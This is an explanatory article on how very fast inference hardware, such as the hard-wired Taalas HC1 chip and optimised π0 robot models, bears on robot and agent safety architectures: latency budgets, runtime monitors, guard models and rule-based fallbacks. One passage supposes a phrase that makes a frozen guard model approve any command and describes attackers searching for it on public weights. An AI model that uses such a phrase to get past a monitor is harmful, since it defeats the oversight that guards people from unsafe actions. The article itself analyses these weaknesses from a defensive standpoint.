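# Does very fast inference for small models change which safety architectures make sense in agents and robots?

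## Control loops, delay and the parts of a safety architecture

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an output. Slow inference keeps a chatbot's user waiting, but in a robot it is also a safety matter, because the robot moves based on older information about its surroundings. Specialised chips now run small models tens of times faster than ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), so designers of robots, and of software agents that act on a computer, have reason to reconsider which jobs to give to learned models and which to fixed rules.

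Software agents and robots both run a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A robot arm reads its cameras and joint sensors, computes a movement, drives its motors and reads the sensors again. A software agent reads a web page or a file, picks a command, runs it and reads the result. The web page usually stays the same while the agent computes, but a cup can slide off a table while a robot is still computing its movement, so most work on delay comes from robotics.

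### Layers and their rates

Most robots run several control loops at once, in layers. Task planning (fetch the cup, then open the cupboard) runs at about 1 to 10 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Visual control, which steers the hand or body from camera images, runs at tens to hundreds of Hz. Joint control, which drives the motors and keeps the limbs stable, runs near 1,000 Hz, or 1 kHz. At 2 Hz, one cycle lasts half a second, and a hand moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres in that time. At 30 Hz, a cycle lasts 33 milliseconds (ms) and the hand travels 3.3 centimetres. At 1 kHz, a cycle lasts 1 ms and the hand travels 1 millimetre.

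Real systems fit these bands only roughly. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a system in which a 2 Hz planner marks a goal in the camera image, a 30 Hz learned policy turns the goal into waypoints, and a conventional controller tracks them. The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) has a 50 Hz learned policy above a 500 Hz low-level controller. In the essay *Ultra Instinct* (2025), Eric Jang of the robot company 1X applied the same idea to decisions in general. Jang put the chatbots of the time at 1 to 2 Hz, because they took about half a second to start answering, and put human choices about where to look and where to place hands and feet at about 10 Hz.

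Upper layers set goals for the lower ones, and the lower ones report whether they can meet them. According to the monograph *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), the layers are ordered this way because motor stabilisation and contact protection "cannot wait for task-level planning".

The learned model in the middle of such a stack is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It usually predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from one inference call. The robot can then keep moving while the model computes the next chunk, but its movements are based on an older image. In *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how many actions a simulated robot carried out before using a new image. Their small VLA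 predicted 50 actions at a time. The robot succeeded in 76% of episodes when it carried out 20 of them and in 56% when it carried out all 50. Each setting had just 50 episodes, so this difference is only suggestive.

### Latency, throughput and the worst case

Latency is the time from an input to the output or action that depends on it. Throughput is the amount of output per second. A model can have both high throughput and high latency. For example, a model that needs 500 ms to produce a chunk of 50 actions has a throughput of 100 actions per second, but even the first action is based on a scene that is half a second old. Similarly, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that a controller's nominal frequency does not by itself measure how quickly the robot reacts.

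Averages can also hide rare, long delays. *Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a VLA into a slow module that interprets the scene and a fast module that produces actions. The robot ran at 20 Hz, which allows 50 ms per step. Over 100 steps, the median delay was 8.7 ms, and 95% of steps took no more than 10.4 ms. But the standard deviation was 26.5 ms, three times the median, because of a few scheduling delays. A single step of about 270 ms would be enough to produce that standard deviation, and it would leave the robot without a fresh command for five control periods.

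For safety, that one step matters more than the other 99. Worst-case latency is the longest delay a system can show. Testing alone does not establish it, because a longer delay could still occur after the test ends. *Physical AI* describes a stricter method for a loop that repeats at a fixed rate. The designer finds upper limits for the computation time, the time lost waiting on other tasks, and the irregularity in when the step starts. The sum of these limits must be less than the deadline.

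*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a looser test, in which developers release a model only if the 99th percentile of its full loop time meets the deadline in every safety-critical scenario. In its invented warehouse example, a model with 94% task success and a 99th percentile of 180 ms misses a 100 ms deadline, while one with 91% success and a 99th percentile of 60 ms meets it. The test still allows one step in a hundred to run late. At 20 Hz, that could mean a late step every five seconds, which might be acceptable for a slow gripper but would not be for a protective stop.

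A vehicle moving at 60 miles per hour travels 2.7 metres during a 100 ms delay. In *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2025) simulated emergency braking with an object detector either on board or on a remote server. The server was usually faster, taking about 29 ms for inference plus 22 ms of network delay, compared with 95 ms on board. Its larger model also detected obstacles earlier. In rarer cases, when network delay rose to 55 to 65 ms, most of the server's advantage disappeared and a fast truck began to brake too late. With even rarer, longer delays, trucks also braked too late at 40 miles per hour.

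### The delay sum

The time between an event in the world and the robot's response is a sum:

total delay = sensing + transfer + inference + communication + actuation

Sensing is the time it takes to capture the image, and transfer is the time it takes to move the image into the computer. Communication includes sending commands and, if the model runs on another machine, network delay and any time spent in a queue. Actuation is the time the motors take to follow the commands. Faster inference shortens only the model's computation time.

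In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured most of these terms on a physical robot. Their VLA refines random numbers into an action chunk over ten passes. They retrained it to need only two passes, which made inference 2.8 times faster. The table adds up their mean values along the path from camera to motion. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical model whose inference takes no time.

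| Term | Ten passes (ms) | Two passes (ms) | Instant model (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing (image capture to timestamp) | 17.7 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Transfer (timestamp to computer) | 32.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Inference | 61.6 | 22.0 | 0 |
| Actuation (command to motion) | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Sum | 127.4 | 87.8 | 65.8 |

The 2.8-fold speedup in inference shortens the total by less than a third, and an infinitely fast chip would shorten it by about half. These figures exclude network and queueing delays, which would make the relative gain even smaller. Wu and colleagues conclude that faster inference alone cannot remove the mismatch between what the controller observes and where the robot is.

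Inference accounts for a different share of the total delay in different robots. The robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a total delay of about 40 ms: 30 ms from the cameras, 5 ms from processing and 5 ms from inference. When the researchers slowed inference to 60 ms, the robot's movements became jittery and its performance fell substantially. Fast inference was therefore necessary, but with inference already at 5 ms, a faster inference chip could cut the total delay by at most an eighth.

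On weak hardware, by contrast, inference can make up most of the delay of each request to the model. When Huang and colleagues ran their VLA on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power computer, it made up about 96%. But those requests filled only 19 to 23% of the length of an episode, so much faster inference can still shorten the whole task only modestly. The rest of the episode included time spent running the simulator, so the share would differ on a physical robot.

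### Why large models have stayed out of the fast layers

The simplest reason is that large models are too slow to run in every control period. In the system of Yan and colleagues, the module that interprets the scene took 319 ms per inference and the action module 4.6 ms. The slower module's time spans more than six control periods at 20 Hz and over 300 at 1 kHz. Designers therefore let the large model run at its own rate and have a smaller, faster part work from its latest result, which is always somewhat out of date. In the same run, the scene interpretation was on average 164 ms old when the action module used it.

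Irregular timing is a separate obstacle. *Physical AI* advises against running a controller and a learned policy in one chain, because motor timing would then depend on the model's variable running time, memory allocation and competition for the processor. Ordinary operating systems make this worse. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a standard Linux scheduler is designed to maximize total work rather than minimize the worst-case delay, so a control loop competes for processor time with logging and networking. A burst of data from one sensor can delay the camera, then planning, then movement.

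A faster chip does not by itself stop a language model from delaying a motor controller that shares its processor. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot chip that ran an eight-billion-parameter language model and a small motor controller on the same processor. With ordinary memory, the controller missed 74% of its deadlines. Putting part of the model in faster read-only memory reduced this only to 72%, because each long block of the model's arithmetic still occupied the processor until it finished. The misses fell to zero after the researchers split those blocks, let the controller run between the pieces, and had a lighter model choose the next phase of the task in a single pass.

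Average speed and guaranteed timing are separate requirements, and progress on them is uneven. VLAs have already reached camera rate on a single consumer graphics card, which largely meets the visual layer's requirement for average speed. Guaranteed timing at 1 kHz is much harder for a large model to achieve.

### Three safety architectures

A safety function, such as a protective stop, is a function whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury. The component that performs it can be learned, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data, or rule-based, meaning engineers write out its behaviour and can inspect it. A safety architecture determines which component controls the motors when something goes wrong.

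In the simplest design, a single-model loop, one learned model maps sensor data to actions with no separate planner or hand-written controller. There is no handover between parts to cause delay or conflict, but all the evidence for safety has to come from training and testing the model. The level at which the model acts also matters. As *Physical AI* observes, a planner can check a proposed task or route before the robot moves, whereas a model that sets motor torques directly leaves little room for later correction.

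Another design pairs the learned model with a learned runtime monitor, which checks the system while it runs and can block an action or hand over control. In software agents, this is often a guard model, which classifies another model's input, output or action as acceptable or not. Inference speed directly affects safety here because a verdict that arrives after a movement is too late to prevent it. The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) ran alongside a robot policy at 10 Hz. It took 27.6 ms or less in 95% of steps, out of 100 ms available, and met all 500 deadlines. This is encouraging, but 500 steps is only 50 seconds of operation. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned filter that replaces unsafe actions took about 43 ms of a 50 ms budget. A fuller version, which searches for a safe action close to the intended one, exceeded the budget more than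 fourfold. Faster hardware would make a better check possible for a monitor like that, but the monitor and the policy could still fail on the same unfamiliar scene because both depend on their training data.

The most conservative design limits the learned model with rules and keeps a simple, trusted fallback controller that takes over when the monitor detects danger. The Simplex architecture is the classic form. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority, so that the learned part supplies skill but keeps control only while the monitor's checks justify it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) says the design is attractive because developers should be able to retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument, but finds that a widely used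 way of certifying such systems does not provide this benefit.

A fallback also has to do more than switch the robot off. A moving base can brake, but a gripper may have to keep holding its load, and an arm held up against gravity may fall if its motors lose power.

Rules have the advantage of needing little computation. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a common division of labour in which learned models interpret the situation and set limits about once a second, and a rule-based filter enforces those limits about a hundred times a second. The filter does not interpret what the objects are. If the limits leave out a hazard, for instance because nobody specified that a hammer can be a weapon, the filter will not catch it, however fast it runs. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), checks at control frequency must need little computation and be fixed in advance,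 while a slow model's judgement can come later if the fast layer can keep the robot safe in the meantime. One system in that survey, AESOP, does this by keeping several escape manoeuvres feasible until the slow model has chosen among them.

Much faster inference could change each of these arrangements, depending on the answers to three questions. First, can a single learned model run the whole loop from camera to motor, within the deadlines of the fastest layer and with enough evidence that it is safe? Second, which safety functions gain from faster inference, given that sensing, braking or a person's reaction may take up most of the delay? Third, do learned components take over checks that fixed rules perform now, or do the rules remain for reasons unrelated to speed?

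## Taalas HC1, a chip with the language model built in

The HC1 is a chip that runs only one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced the chip in February 2026. The model has 8 billion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. For a single user, the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with about 230 for the same model on an H200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Most of the difference comes from where each chip stores the weights.

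### Memory bandwidth

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through all its layers, and each layer multiplies its input by its own weights. The new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model cannot start on a token before it has finished the previous one. Every pass uses practically all the weights. They do not fit in a GPU's on-chip memory, so the GPU keeps them in separate memory chips and reads them again for each token.

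At the usual 2 bytes per weight, the amount to read is

8 billion weights × 2 bytes = 16 GB per token

The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes (TB) per second from its memory, so one pass takes at least 3.3 ms and a single user cannot receive more than 300 tokens per second. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives a figure of 230 tokens per second, about three quarters of that limit. Each token needs about 16 billion operations, and an H200 can perform nearly a thousand trillion per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 16 microseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99% of the pass.

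Data centres use that idle capacity by batching, or processing many users' requests together so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. SemiAnalysis' *ultra high interactivity on nvidia* describes how larger batches raise each GPU's total output but usually make each user wait longer for each token. A GPU's total throughput can therefore be far above 230 tokens per second, but this does not help a robot or software agent waiting for one answer.

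Smaller weights help more. At 3 bits per weight, the model takes up 3 GB and the H200's limit rises to 1,600 tokens per second, which is still about a tenth of the HC1's speed.

### Weights in the circuit

Taalas removed the reading step by encoding a finished model's weights in the chip's transistors, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). The weights sit in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes when it lays down the chip's metal wiring. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) reports that a single transistor both stores a weight and performs its multiplication. Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on an 815-square-millimetre die, an average of between six and seven per weight across the whole chip.

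A smaller block of rewritable memory, called SRAM, holds the data that changes. This includes the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far.

At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which have to run in order, so each layer gets less than 2 microseconds. To match this rate with 2-byte weights, a GPU would have to read 272 TB per second, 57 times the H200's memory bandwidth.

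### Time per verdict

For a guard model, the time to a complete verdict matters more than the token rate. A 20-token verdict has room for a label and a few words of explanation, while a model that reasons in writing before it decides might produce 500 tokens. The table shows the time for each length, calculated from generation speeds for Llama 3.1 8B. The B200 speed comes from Notebookcheck, and the others come from heise online. The B200 is a newer NVIDIA GPU, and Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq make specialised inference chips.

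| Hardware | Tokens per second | 20-token verdict | 500 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 230 | 87 ms | 2.2 s |
| NVIDIA B200 | 353 | 57 ms | 1.4 s |
| Groq | 609 | 33 ms | 0.82 s |
| SambaNova | 916 | 22 ms | 0.55 s |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | 10 ms | 0.26 s |
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 1.2 ms | 29 ms |

The test conditions differed. Taalas ran the HC1 in its own laboratory, while the figures for the three specialised rivals come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The comparison with GPUs also depends on the baseline. The HC1 is 48 times as fast as a B200 by Notebookcheck's figure, while ITdaily's headline, *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*, implies a baseline of about 600 tokens per second. The HC1's own speed is not in much doubt. heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens per second on the public chatbot, and the developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Taalas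 serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, wrote that it was so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot.

Neither GPU can finish a 20-token verdict within the 50 ms control period of a 20 Hz robot, but all four specialised systems can. For short verdicts, the HC1 therefore mainly adds spare time before a deadline that other chips already meet. For 500 tokens of written reasoning, Cerebras would need five control periods, while the HC1 would need about three fifths of one. Judging by generation time alone, a monitor on the HC1 could therefore reason before each decision within the visual control loop.

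### What the speed figure leaves out

A guard model has to read the material it is judging before it can give a verdict. A GPU reads much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel and use each weight many times each time it loads it from memory. For a 10,000-token record of an agent's work, the arithmetic would take an H200 at least 160 ms. Adding an 87 ms verdict brings the total to about a quarter of a second. Taalas measured its chip's speed with about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and doesn't give a separate reading speed. If the HC1 read no faster than it writes, the same record would take 590 ms, and the GPU could finish first. The chip may well read faster than that, but its reading speed can't be determined from its generation speed.

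Long prompts also take up memory. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B adds 65,536 numbers to its key-value cache, or 131 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number. A 10,000-token record needs 1.3 GB, a lot for the SRAM of any single chip of ordinary size. Users can adjust the HC1's context window, the amount of text the model can consider, but only within the memory available.

A robot would need a different model because Llama 3.1 8B accepts only text. Otherwise, another model would first have to describe the camera image in words, which takes time and can leave out the hazard. ITdaily suggests robots and cars as future uses for hard-wired chips, but according to heise online, Taalas has aimed at data centres rather than at chips inside devices. Even a hard-wired robot model would remove only the inference part of the delay between camera and motor.

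If the chip is in a data centre, each verdict also has to cross a network. With the 22 ms network delay used in the braking simulation by Sharma and colleagues, a 20-token verdict would take 109 ms from an H200 and 23 ms from an HC1. The delay would reduce the HC1's speed advantage from 74 times for token generation alone to less than five times for the whole response.

The speed is also an average, so it doesn't limit the longest delay. A fixed circuit that performs the same operations for every token should have fairly regular timing, but requests to a shared service can still wait in a queue. The delay also varies with the length of the reasoning, since 100 tokens would take 6 ms and 2,000 would take 118 ms. A designer with a 50 ms deadline would have to cap the number of tokens and decide what the system does when the model reaches the cap without a verdict.

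Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 compresses the model to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes the model perform somewhat worse than it does on GPUs. In The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a contractor who worked with Taalas on evaluation and compression says the effect on quality is clear. For a guard model, lower quality could mean more missed dangers or more false alarms. General chat quality doesn't predict either one well, so a developer would have to test the compressed model on the guard task.

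The Kaitchup suggests using some of the speed to improve accuracy, for example by sampling several answers and choosing the best. An HC1 could produce more than 70 verdicts in the 87 ms that an H200 needs for one, and a majority vote of nine would take 11 ms. If each verdict were wrong 10% of the time and the errors were independent, the vote would be wrong in about 0.09% of cases. Nine verdicts from the same weights on the same input are far from independent, though, so voting would remove some of the random errors but do little about a danger that the model consistently fails to recognise.

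### Chips that can load new weights

Cerebras and Groq also keep weights close to the arithmetic circuits, but they use SRAM, which an operator can rewrite. SRAM takes up much more room, because a standard cell uses six transistors to store one bit. A 16-bit weight therefore needs 96 transistors for storage alone. Cerebras makes room by building one chip from an entire silicon wafer. The chip turns 15 kW of power into heat, according to heise online. Memory is still tight, and the investment firm Activant Capital estimates that about half of all requests from coding agents exceed the longest context Cerebras supports. A monitor that must read an agent's whole history could hit the same limit.

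Groq spreads a model over many smaller chips. NVIDIA licensed the technology in December 2025 and presented the Groq 3, a new chip based on it, in March 2026, so the Groq speed in the table is from an earlier generation of chip. NVIDIA sells the new chips in a rack of 256, with 128 GB of SRAM and a combined memory bandwidth of 40,000 TB per second. Each chip holds half a gigabyte, so Llama 3.1 8B with 2-byte weights would need at least 32 chips.

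Dividing that bandwidth by 16 GB gives a limit of 2.5 million tokens per second for one user. No real system would come close, because the layers run in sequence and the chips have to exchange results, so memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck. NVIDIA's design adds another exchange for every token, since ordinary GPUs still read the prompt and compute attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. The rack is meant for models far larger than 8 billion weights, which would not fit on the HC1.

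### Power, cost and later changes

An HC1 card draws about 250 watts according to The Kaitchup, or about 200 according to Futurum. A ten-card server draws 2.5 kW, which ordinary air cooling can handle. This power draw is modest for a data centre but high for a battery-powered robot. Bajic says the system costs a twentieth as much to build as the previous state of the art and uses a tenth of the power.

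The Kaitchup puts the cost of generation on the HC1 at $0.0075 per million tokens, while Cerebras charges $0.10 for the same model. A million 20-token verdicts would cost 15 cents on the HC1 and $2 on Cerebras. Adding a 1,000-token prompt to each verdict, at the same rate per token, would raise the totals to $7.65 and $102. At these prices, cost is no longer a strong reason to check only a sample of an agent's actions.

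Each model needs its own chip. Taalas says it can turn a model that is new to it into working hardware in two months. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), this is faster than ordinary chip design because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. The gap was longer for the first product, the HC1, which appeared 19 months after its model, Llama 3.1.

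Once the factory has made the chip, the only way to change the model itself is to add low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to a layer's output:

output = W·x + B·(A·x)

Here x is the layer's input and W is the matrix of weights fixed in metal. A and B are thin matrices, stored in SRAM, that developers can train and replace. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, contains 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. An adapter of that size is often enough to teach a model a new format or a narrow task. It is less certain how far it can correct a deeper fault.

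### Frozen weights and patching

Fixed weights are attractive to anyone who has to certify a safety function, because the chip keeps running the same weights that the assessor tested. The supplier cannot update them, and an intruder who takes over the server cannot alter them. When a provider hosts the model, it may replace the tested version without the customer knowing.

This guarantee does not extend to the adapters, the instructions in the prompt or the software that turns a verdict into a blocked action. The operator or an attacker can still change these, so a certificate would have to cover them as well. A guard model with fixed weights can also become less suited to its job. For example, it may start making mistakes when a company gives its agents a new tool.

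A flaw discovered after installation is a harder problem. Suppose a certain phrase makes the guard model approve any command. On a GPU or a Cerebras system, the developer can retrain the model, test it and load the new weights. On an HC1, the quickest remedy is a fixed rule that blocks the phrase, but attackers can reword it. An adapter trained on examples of the attack would probably work better, but it would change the certified model's behaviour, so the developer would have to repeat the tests. The original fault would also remain in the chip. To replace the weights entirely, the developer would have to retrain the model, wait about two months for new silicon and install a new card in every machine.

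Llama 3.1 8B is public, so attackers can also search for such phrases on their own copy for as long as they like. Compression makes the chip's version slightly different, so some attacks would fail on it. The rest would work until the operator added a defence or replaced the card.

A data centre waiting for new cards can send requests to a GPU and accept slower verdicts, but a robot or wearable device may have no such alternative. *AI baked into silicon* points out that buyers of a device with a hard-coded model would be stuck with that model, and that the producer might welcome this as a reason for them to buy a new device the following year. If the model served a safety function, a known flaw would remain until the owner bought a replacement.

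Hard-wired weights therefore suit narrow checks that change slowly and face no deliberate attack, preferably backed by a rewritable model or a set of rules. For a guard model that has to withstand attackers, being able to replace the weights probably matters more than cutting the verdict time from 10 ms to 1.2 ms. The case for the HC1 is stronger if the guard has to reason at length within a few tens of milliseconds, because the rewritable chips in the table are too slow for that.

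### AMD's purchase and the second generation

On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. AMD said it completed the purchase on 17 November, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that is conditional.

The future of the second-generation chip, the HC2, is less clear. In February, Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform in the spring, then a frontier model on the HC2, to be deployed in the winter. The HC2 was to be denser and faster, and to use standard 4-bit weights to recover some of the lost quality. At the time, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a chip for a 20-billion-parameter Llama model would come first, by the summer. In August, it reported a target of about 20 billion parameters for the HC2 itself.

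A frontier model would have to be spread over many such chips. The Kaitchup cites a simulation in which a multi-chip system runs DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, at about 12,000 tokens per second for one user. At 20 billion parameters per chip, the model would need 34 chips, each with different weights built in. A patch that changed weights throughout the model would require remaking all 34.

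In its August statement, AMD says it plans to add Taalas's technology to its range of AI accelerators and build systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. The statement does not mention the HC2 or give a date for a new Taalas chip. Futurum doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its present form and thinks AMD may hardwire only part of a GPU for a particular customer's workload. If the rest of that chip stayed programmable, developers could keep the weights most likely to need correction in rewritable memory, though this would make the chip somewhat slower.

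## Catching a falling pen with a single robot model

A robot needs a model that accepts images and outputs movements, and a fast text-only chip cannot run one. In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran such a model on every frame of a 30 Hz camera using one RTX 4090, a consumer NVIDIA graphics card. They tested its speed in a small single-model loop, in which the model had to close a gripper on a falling pen. It caught the pen in all ten trials.

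### The three parts of π0

The model was π0, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It combines a vision encoder, a language model and an action expert (Black, Brown et al., *π0*, 2024). The 400-million-parameter vision encoder converts each camera image into tokens. The 2.6-billion-parameter language model processes these tokens together with the written instruction and stores the intermediate results. The 300-million-parameter action expert uses those results to produce a chunk of future actions, typically 50.

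The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten passes. In each pass it predicts a direction of change and moves the numbers a tenth of the way:

new actions = old actions + 0.1 × v(old actions, context)

Here v is the predicted direction, and the context is the stored results and the robot's joint positions. The vision encoder and language model run once per chunk, but the action expert runs ten times, so it takes up more of the total time than you would expect from its size.

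### From 106 to 27 milliseconds

Ma and colleagues compared three ways of running π0 on the RTX 4090. The times are in milliseconds per inference.

| Software | One image | Two images | Three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 105.0 | 106.5 | 113.9 |
| Physical Intelligence's own code | 43.8 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 20.0 | 27.3 | 36.8 |

With two images, their version is almost four times as fast as the plain one and twice as fast as the developer's own.

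The largest speedup came from removing work on the CPU. Each inference runs more than a thousand small GPU programs, and in the plain version Python code launches them one at a time. Ma and colleagues recorded the whole sequence once and let the GPU replay it, which roughly halved the inference time. This works because π0 performs the same operations on every run.

They saved another 7 to 8 ms by merging consecutive calculations and precomputing the values that depend only on the pass number. They also skipped the language model's last layer, since the action expert does not use its output. The remaining savings came from dividing the arithmetic more evenly among the GPU's processing units and reducing memory traffic. None of these changes made the model smaller. The researchers estimate that even ideal software would take 20.6 ms for two images on this card, so little room for improvement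 remains without a different model or hardware.

At 30 Hz, a new image arrives every 33.3 ms. If inference takes 34 ms, the system falls slightly further behind with each frame and has to skip about one in 50. An event that first appears in a skipped frame isn't processed until the next frame, 33 ms later. The two-image version meets the limit, but the three-image version takes 36.8 ms and would skip about one frame in eleven, which matters because a typical two-armed robot has at least three cameras.

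Reaction time also depends on how often the model starts an inference. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an event can occur just before an inference starts or just after, so the reaction time ranges from one inference delay to that delay plus the interval between inferences. Black and colleagues needed 73 ms per inference with three images, but on most of their robots they started one only every 500 ms. This gives a reaction time of 73 to 573 ms, with an average of 323 ms, excluding camera and motor delays. Running the same software continuously would have reduced the average to about 110 ms. The two-image version of Ma and colleagues, which runs on every frame, averages 44 ms. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using new images more often. Faster inference makes this easier, but it was partly possible without it.

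### The pen

The apparatus had two grippers, one above the other. The upper one dropped a marker pen, and the lower one had to catch it after a fall of about 30 cm. An ordinary 30 Hz USB camera filmed the lower gripper and the pen. The upper gripper was out of frame, so the model could not observe the release directly. The model received the current and previous frames, which together gave an indication of the pen's speed.

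To create the training data, the researchers used a fixed rule that closed the lower gripper 200 ms after each release, which caught the pen every time. They recorded 600 of these episodes, varying the height of the fall slightly, as well as the camera's position. π0 learned to output a schedule for the gripper from the images, with 0 for "do nothing" and 1 for "close".

A pen takes 247 ms to fall 30 cm and is then moving at 2.4 metres per second. At that speed, it travels 8 cm in one camera frame, more than half the length of a typical marker, so the robot has to time its catch to within a few tens of milliseconds. When the researchers tried the game with people, 30 cm was about the shortest fall a person could react to.

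The task is a very easy test of what the model can learn. Ma and colleagues call the learning result trivial and say they would expect the same from LeNet, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s. The test shows that a model with billions of parameters can respond in time. It provides little evidence about whether such a model chooses the right action in a complicated scene, because the only decision was when to close one gripper.

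### Where the rest of the 200 milliseconds goes

Ma and colleagues put the whole reaction time at under 200 ms. The delays that they list add up to a similar figure:

| Part of the delay | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 0 to 33 |
| Camera processing and transfer | about 67 |
| Inference | 27 |
| Closing the gripper | up to 60 |
| Sum | about 154 to 187 |

Inference accounts for about a sixth of the total reaction time, and the camera takes more than twice as long as inference. Even if inference were instant, the reaction time would still be up to 160 ms. The researchers had already avoided the RealSense cameras common in robotics research because they had measured a delay of more than 100 ms in those cameras.

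A complete robot arm adds more delay than a gripper. A follow-up paper, *Realtime-VLA V2* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), measured 88 ms between the camera exposing an image and the computer receiving it, and another 150 ms before the arm's position caught up with a command. Most of the 150 ms came from the arm's built-in position controller. With 27 ms of inference, the total is 265 ms, and the model accounts for about a tenth of it.

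Yang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the pen experiment, put two conventional optimisers between the VLA and the arm. The first spreads out sudden accelerations in the model's planned movement. They added it because, in their words, "we cannot rely on a model to guarantee smoothness". The second runs on the robot's own computer, corrects for the arm's lag and enforces limits on position, speed and acceleration. When the task changed from controlling one gripper to moving an arm quickly, the design changed from a single-model loop to a learned model above a rule-based controller.

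### The proposed 480 Hz loop

Ma and colleagues also propose a way for π0 to respond faster than the camera rate. The vision encoder and language model mainly keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while the action expert mainly waits for data from memory. Running them at the same time uses both resources better. In a timing test, one run of the vision and language parts and 16 passes of the action expert took 32.7 ms, just within one frame of a camera running at 30 frames per second. This allows 480 action passes per second.

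In the proposed design, the vision and language parts process each new image at 30 Hz, while the action expert runs continuously using their latest results. A force sensor that can provide over 2,000 readings per second feeds the action expert directly. Each pass completes part of the planned movement, so the robot need not wait for all ten passes. The researchers expect that such a model could respond to a sudden force in about 2 ms, for example with an emergency stop. A slower text stream of 30 tokens per second would handle instructions and reasoning.

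The timing test ran on a GPU, with no robot or force sensor, and Ma and colleagues describe the rest as a sketch. They also note that 480 outputs per second would not make the robot react faster unless new sensor data influenced those outputs.

Later systems implement parts of the idea. *FlashVLA* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2026) keeps several action chunks at different stages of refinement, so that each pass completes one chunk and advances the others. It controlled a real arm at 30 Hz or more and reduced inference to 26.7 ms on an RTX 4090, compared with 29.2 ms for Ma and colleagues' method on the same model. *FAVLA* (2026) comes closer to the force loop because its action expert runs several times within a chunk, using new force readings, and runs more often when the model predicts unstable contact.

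Another approach speeds up most inferences but does not improve the worst-case latency. In *Realtime-VLA FLASH*, Niu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use a small model to draft the actions and the action expert to check them. The fastest rounds take 7.8 ms and the average is 19.1 ms, compared with 58 ms for full inference. The system still runs full inference if the draft fails the check or the gripper is about to open or close. These slow rounds occur when the robot needs the most precision.

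Even a working 480 Hz loop would be slower than a motor controller, which usually runs at 1 kHz. A fixed force limit in the motor controller can also trigger an emergency stop with only a single comparison. A learned check would be worth the extra computation if it could distinguish a collision from the contact that a task requires, but nobody has yet tested whether it can at this speed.

### What a faster chip would change on the robot

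An RTX 4090 suits a workbench better than a battery-powered robot. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimated π0's speed on other hardware with VLA-Perf, a calculation tool from NVIDIA's research group. For each operation, the tool takes the larger of two times:

time = max(operations ÷ peak computing rate, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

The table shows their results for three images and ten passes, without network delay. Jetson Thor is NVIDIA's computer for use inside robots, and the B100 is a data-centre GPU. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical chip that generates actions instantly.

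| Hardware | Vision (ms) | Language (ms) | Action (ms) | Total (ms) | Rate (Hz) | Rate with free action generation (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 6.1 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 52.6 | 19 | 38 |
| RTX 4090 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32 | 42 |
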